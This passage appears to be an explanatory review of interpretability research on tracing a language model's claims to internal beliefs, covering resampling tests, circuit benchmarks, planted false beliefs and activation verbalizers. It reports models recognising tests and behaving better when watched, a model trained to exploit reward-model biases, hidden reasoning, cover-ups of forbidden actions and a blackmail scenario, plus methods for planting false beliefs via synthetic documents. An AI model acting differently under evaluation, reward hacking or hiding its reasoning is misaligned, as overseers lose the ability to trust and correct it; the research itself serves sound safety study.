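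One way to find the important sentences is to interrupt the model after each one and make it answer immediately. By this measure, calculations mattered most. But a necessary step that the model always takes late will make every earlier sentence look unimportant, because the model can't yet answer correctly at those points. So Bogdan and colleagues also let the model finish its reasoning:

1. Cut the text just before a sentence and have the model continue it 100 times.
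2. Keep only the continuations that begin with a sentence of clearly different meaning.
3. Have the model continue 100 times from just after the original sentence.
4. Compare the final answers from the two sets, using KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

For example, if a question has only two possible answers, and the model gets the right one 90 per cent of the time with the original sentence and 50 per cent without it, the sentence has an importance of about 0.51. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step scored higher than those that recalled facts or calculated. The calculations were often necessary, but earlier sentences had already determined that the model would do them.

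In one problem, the model had to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It started by working towards 20, because each of the five base-16 digits takes up four binary digits. The correct answer is 19, since the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. A model that starts this way has to abandon its first approach to reach 19, and the sentence where it does so may matter more to the final claim than the calculation that ends in 19.

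Continuing the text measures a sentence's total effect, including its effects through other sentences. To isolate direct effects, Bogdan and colleagues kept the text fixed, blocked all attention to one sentence, and measured how much the predictions for later tokens changed. The average correlation between the two measures was 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The researchers consider this substantial given the random variation and the difference between direct and total effects, but it is too weak for either measure to replace the other for explaining a particular claim.

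Their costs also differ greatly. At these average lengths, continuing the text 100 times from each sentence would generate about 30 million tokens, over 7,000 times as many as in the original reasoning. Blocking attention takes one run per sentence, or about 600,000 tokens in total. If the 30-claim answer followed this reasoning, the same 144 runs, extended over the answer, could also measure each sentence's direct effect on all 30 decisive tokens. (These are estimates, not published costs.)

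Both methods can show that a claim depends on the sentence "Dallas is in Texas", but neither identifies a belief-like state. The researcher still has to find out which internal state made the model write that sentence, and whether the claim depends on that state too. The written reasoning may also omit a step the claim depends on.

### Why two leading teams changed course

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains why the company's interpretability team stopped pursuing near-complete reverse-engineering of models. The team was disappointed with the progress so far, and wrote that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviour that matters most today, which involves large models, complex environments and long chains of thought. Random sampling, tool use and multi-turn conversations make the computation much more complicated. Dictionaries still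 reconstruct activations with significant errors, and self-repair makes interventions hard to interpret.

For matching claims in long answers, sampling and self-repair are probably the harder problems to solve, because a better dictionary wouldn't remove either. The team argues that most researchers would achieve more by testing their methods on practical tasks, though it doesn't rule out that the original goal could be achieved with more time and investment. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Nanda illustrated what such tasks can reveal with the team's finding that SAEs were worse than simple probes at detecting known concepts.

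The team's leading example was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests but was unusually good at recognising when it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers took the difference in activations between one prompt about being in a test and one about talking to a real user, and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent, which is evidence that some of the good behaviour depended on recognising the tests. The method needed no dictionary or graph. But Google DeepMind warns that such an effect is hard to distinguish from a side effect of the intervention. The result also covers behaviour across many tests, so it doesn't explain any single answer.

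Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now prioritises work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months, including monitoring models for misaligned thinking that they don't write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

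One reason is that written reasoning may be becoming a less complete record. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic had already reported that Mythos 5 sometimes recognised a test, or reasoned about being graded, without mentioning it. In an earlier test, a Claude model had the opportunity to blackmail someone and chose not to. Anthropic reported that the model's written reasoning sometimes expressed no suspicion, yet a verbalizer described its activations with sentences such as "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

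If models do more of their reasoning internally, measuring the influence of written sentences will explain fewer of their claims. Researchers would then have to find more of the intermediate steps in activations, where each candidate step takes longer to identify and test.

Another reason is that researchers need to investigate unwanted behaviour by Claude and other AI systems. Lindsey mentions cyber exploits aimed at real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigating these cases often means asking what the model was "thinking" when it acted, which is the same problem as matching a claim to a belief-like state. But here someone has already picked out the action to explain, so the team can spend hours on it, which would be impractical for each of the 30 claims in an ordinary answer.

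## Checking matches where the right answer is known or controlled

Suppose a team concludes that a model's answer "Austin" depended on "Dallas is in Texas". Checking this match would require an independent record of what the model believed when it answered, and no such record exists. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they can't check their own verbalizer against a model's true belief, because nobody can observe it. Asking the model afterwards wouldn't solve the problem, because it might answer dishonestly or connect clues from the conversation that it hadn't connected when it made the claim.

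Researchers test their methods on cases where they built the mechanism, planted the belief, or changed something that should have changed the belief.

### Small worlds and built models

The classic example of a simple setting with a known answer is a network trained on Othello moves. The moves determine the board, so researchers could check every probe reading against the actual position. To test whether the network used the board to choose its next move, they had to edit its activations.

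*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) studies 270 models trained to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fit all the training data. A counting rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, while a nesting rule also requires the brackets to pair up properly. Only the counting rule accepts "())(", so a model's answers on new strings like this one show which rule it learned. Internal signs, such as attention heads that track nesting, broadly predicted the rule. But some types of these heads suppressed the nesting rule instead of supporting it, so finding such a head didn't guarantee that the model followed the nesting rule.

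Researchers can also train a model to carry out an algorithm of their choice, so they know in advance which connections matter. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) did this for the task about John and Mary and used several methods to rank the model's connections. They scored each method by its AUROC, which here is the chance that it ranks a random connection from the true circuit above a random one outside it. The best method, a refined gradient estimate, scored 0.81, a random ranking scored 0.44, and exact patching of one connection at a time scored 0.28.

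Mueller and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why exact patching can do badly. It is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and the effect of changing one connection may not reliably predict the effect of changing several. Interventions are therefore not automatically a reliable standard for judging other methods. The test is also limited because someone designed the circuit, and a method that recovers it might still fail on the messier circuits that models develop in ordinary training.

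### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The built model is one part of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The rest uses ordinary models, including Llama 3.1 8B, where nobody knows the true circuit. One track asks methods to find circuits. The researchers keep only the connections a method ranks highest, patch in values from a different prompt everywhere else, and measure how much of the logit margin survives:

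faithfulness = (margin with the circuit − margin with nothing kept) / (full margin − margin with nothing kept)

They repeat this for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the connections to all of them. The final score is the average gap between faithfulness and 1, so 0 is best. On Llama, random circuits scored about 0.74. A gradient estimate averaged over several steps between the two prompts did best overall, scoring 0.01 or less on the John and Mary task and on arithmetic, and between 0.11 and 0.22 on multiple-choice questions. A method that only checks whether one component's output resembles another's input scored between 0.22 and 0.83.

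These results support using gradient estimates to choose what to test. They don't cover attribution graphs built with transcoders, and a circuit with a perfect score may still be one of several that fit.

The other track is closer to matching. A researcher proposes a variable that the model might use, and each method has to find the part of the activation that holds it. In the sum 17 + 25, for example, the variable could be the 1 carried to the tens column. The researcher then replaces the part the method picked with the corresponding part of the activation for 30 + 47, which has no carry. If the method picked the right part, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42.

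The table shows how often Llama gave the predicted answer after such a swap, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses:

| What the method selects | Position of the right option | Country of a city | Carried 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained for the variable | 77% (91%) | 58% (64%) | 54% (65%) |
| Plain neurons | 66% (73%) | 53% (59%) | 47% (58%) |
| SAE features | 58% (65%) | 50% (57%) | 38% (55%) |
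| The whole activation | 46% (68%) | 47% (53%) | 35% (45%) |

"Neurons" here are the individual numbers in the residual stream, not the MLP neurons that other researchers have used to trace circuits. Across the benchmark, SAE features were generally no better than these neurons. The trained directions did best, partly because training adjusts them to make the swaps succeed, while the other methods can only select from existing units.

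A low score is also ambiguous because, as Mueller and colleagues point out, the models may not have a variable for the carried 1. The benchmark leaves out every question a model answered wrongly, so it doesn't test how well the methods explain false claims.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a contest based on the benchmark. Combining several rankings improved the circuits, and non-linear methods were substantially better at locating variables. The second result needs some caution, because a more flexible method may also force the predicted answer in more ways that the model doesn't normally use.

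### Planting a false belief

Planting a belief gives researchers a specific proposition to look for. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted 24 false facts, usually in separate copies of Llama 3.3 70B. One was that cakes should bake at 450°F rather than the usual 350°F. In their main method, a language model writes 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the fact as true. The researchers then train the target model on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web texts. They compared this method with stating the fact in the prompt and with AlphaEdit, which edits weights directly.

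Researchers measured how deeply a model held a fact by giving it tasks where the fact mattered only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven. They also told the model that it had just been trained on something false, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly failed these tests. Models that had only read the fact in a prompt used it in many tasks but often gave it up when challenged. Models trained on documents that stated the fact usually kept it, unless the fact was wildly implausible.

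A model may apply a planted belief in some tasks and reject it in others. In one case, researchers planted the belief that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used this law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that contained it. Knowing which belief was planted therefore doesn't establish what the model represented as true on a particular occasion.

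Slocum and colleagues then trained ordinary truth probes on general knowledge and applied them to the planted falsehoods. Except for the most implausible falsehoods, the probes mostly classified the planted falsehood as true and the real fact as false. They did this for the prompted models too, even though those models often abandoned the falsehood when challenged. A probe result of "true" therefore doesn't show whether the model firmly believes a claim or is only going along with it.

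In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any direction that could separate planted falsehoods from truths. They planted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 they hadn't planted, and repeatedly trained a probe on 59 of the 60 and tested it on the one left out. These probes caught most of the planted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

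But a model can represent a planted fact differently without disbelieving it. The researchers examined one such probe with an SAE and found that it relied partly on features for how normal or surprising something is. Words for surprise were much more common in the synthetic documents than in ordinary web text, so the probe may have picked up the documents' style.

Planted beliefs may also be unusually easy to find. Training on a narrow subject makes a model bring up that subject where it doesn't belong, and the researchers could reduce this effect but not eliminate it. A method that finds the planted belief about cake temperature might miss a belief the model picked up from a few scattered sentences.

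In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to make planted beliefs easy to switch on and off. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by a tag stating its fact, so that the model would learn to believe whatever the tag contained. After training on 10,000 facts, the model acted on new ones without mentioning the tag in 86 per cent of its responses to simple questions, compared with 9 per cent for the original model. Words such as "false" and "wrong" also appeared in the Jacobian lens about as rarely as they did for true facts. The beliefs were less robust to challenges than those planted with documents about a single fact. Sutradhar and Roger also tried facts about the model's own situation, but did not claim that it believed them, because behaviour alone can't show whether a model believes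 such a fact or is just complying.

### Making a scenario look more or less like a test

Some beliefs are hard to plant but easy to make more or less likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their verbalizer could detect when Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test without saying so. They took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the verbalizer describe the activations at those tokens. A language model judged whether each description referred to a test, and it agreed with two of the researchers on 97 per cent of 186 descriptions. They flagged a transcript if any of its 50 descriptions referred to a test.

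The researchers first compared tests with real use. They flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. Among 50 ordinary transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, they flagged two, both about designing evaluations. Anthropic reports rates of 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1 per cent for ordinary conversations with Claude.

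They also steered the model, using the difference in activations between a test prompt and a control prompt. On all six evaluations they tried, the rate rose when they added this difference and fell when they subtracted it.

Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. One chemistry exam question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The rate fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

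The descriptions changed in the predicted direction each time, which is better evidence than a plausible description of a single transcript. But each comparison varied something besides the model's belief. Tests and real conversations contain different text, as do original and rewritten prompts, so the verbalizer might detect that a text resembles a test when the model hasn't concluded that it is one. The two flagged coding transcripts suggest that discussing evaluations can be enough to trigger a flag. Steering leaves the prompt unchanged but adds a direction associated with tests to the activations the verbalizer reads, so the verbalizer may only be describing what the researchers added.

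Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that the rates rise and fall with the model's suspicion. A rate of 20 per cent doesn't mean the model gives the scenario a 20 per cent chance of being a test. In the blackmail scenario, the model openly mentioned a test more often than the verbalizer detected one, and even descriptions of tokens next to such a remark didn't reflect it. These experiments weren't designed to show whether any particular response depended on the suspicion.

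### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

The same researchers tried a task that did require finding a cause. They used the model that, to exploit its reward model (the program that scored its answers in training), had been adding rhymes about writing poems. The model's creators had trained it on invented research describing 52 biases in reward models, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. An AI agent had to question the model, examine it with tools, and explain its odd behavior. The agent succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases.

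Without access to the training data, agents won 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the verbalizer and less than 3 per cent without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. SAEs did not reliably help. When agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, search alone worked well and the verbalizer added nothing.

Despite the improvement, the agents still failed at least 85 per cent of the time without the training data. The result also depended on the layer. A verbalizer trained at a layer two thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The verbalizer also started as a copy of the model under investigation, so some of what it wrote may have come from its own weights.

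The audit concerned a general motive, but Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested explanations of single answers in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They gave 31 multiple-choice questions to Qwen3-8B, with a black square marking the right option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. If the model got the last question wrong, they removed that square and asked again. A changed answer meant that the square had influenced the model. A judge then tried to tell from the verbalizer's description of the activation at the square whether the square had influenced the model.

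The descriptions became more useful for this during the first 100 rounds of training and then stopped improving. Giving the verbalizer activations from many layers and earlier positions helped on most of the other tests, but not on this one. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. They cite a study in which several methods of reading activations, including this kind of verbalizer, predicted the effects of editing a prompt no better than reading the transcript did. If they are right, even a perfect description of the activations couldn't reliably establish what an answer depends on.

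### A test with two planted beliefs

The black-square test checks whether one known influence was at work. To test matching directly, researchers would plant two beliefs that each lead to the same claim, make sure the model uses only one of them, and check whether each method identifies the one it used.

Suppose researchers invent several hundred people and train a model on documents that give each person a home city and an employer. They also teach the model that tax form K goes to the country where the person lives and form M goes to the country where the employer is based. One of these people, Mira Sollen, lives in Lyon and works for Renault, so the model should answer "France" when asked where to send either form. Its answer should depend on the belief that she lives in Lyon for form K, and on the belief that she works for Renault for form M.

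The test could then run as follows:

1. Train several models and reverse the rule in half of them, so that nobody can tell from the transcript alone which fact a model used.
2. Leave the people in the test out of all training questions about forms, so that the models can't memorise a direct link from "Sollen" to "France".
3. Ask about Sollen's home and employer separately, to check that the model has learned both facts.
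4. Train two more copies of each model, changing only the test people's homes in one and only their employers in the other. If the answer becomes "Japan" when Sollen lives in Osaka, but the margin hardly changes when Sollen works for Toyota, the original answer probably depended on the home city.
5. Give each method the original run and have it name the fact that the answer depended on. Also allow it to answer "both", "neither" or "can't tell".

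Step 4 provides the answer key without relying on any of the methods being tested. The key is imperfect because a retrained copy may not work exactly like the original. Some answers may also be overdetermined, and the researchers should score those separately. They could include a few people whose documents state directly which country gets their forms, so that "neither" is sometimes correct.

The planted facts have to be in the weights. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that reading activations can outperform reading the transcript only when the model learned a secret in fine-tuning. A tag in the prompt would be easier to change, but it would show the facts to anyone who read the transcript. The verbalizer should also come from a version of the model that was never trained on the documents, so that it can't get where Sollen lives from its own weights.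 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their verbalizers seem to work across different versions of a model, though they didn't study this carefully.

Methods that need candidates would receive both facts and some false candidates. A verbalizer would receive none and have to name Lyon or Renault to score, since a general reference to France fits both facts. Guessing between the two facts would score 50 per cent on average. With 200 independent questions, a score above about 57 per cent would be hard to explain by luck. But questions about the same model aren't independent, because a method that works out the model's rule will get them all right, so 20 models with 10 questions each would be better than 2 models with 100.

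A truth probe, however accurate, should do no better than guessing, because the model represents both facts as true. An attribution graph might show whether features for Lyon or Renault raised the logit for "France", but it might not show why the model retrieved one fact rather than the other if that choice happened in the frozen attention. Patching might do best, since replacing Lyon with Osaka tests the dependence directly, but this is worth checking because patching scored poorly on the built circuit.

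A harder version would replace the employer with a user who says they hope the form goes to France. Half the models would learn to answer according to the home city, and the other half would learn to give the answer the user hopes for. All of them would still answer "France" about Sollen, and each method would have to distinguish the honest answers from the flattering ones.
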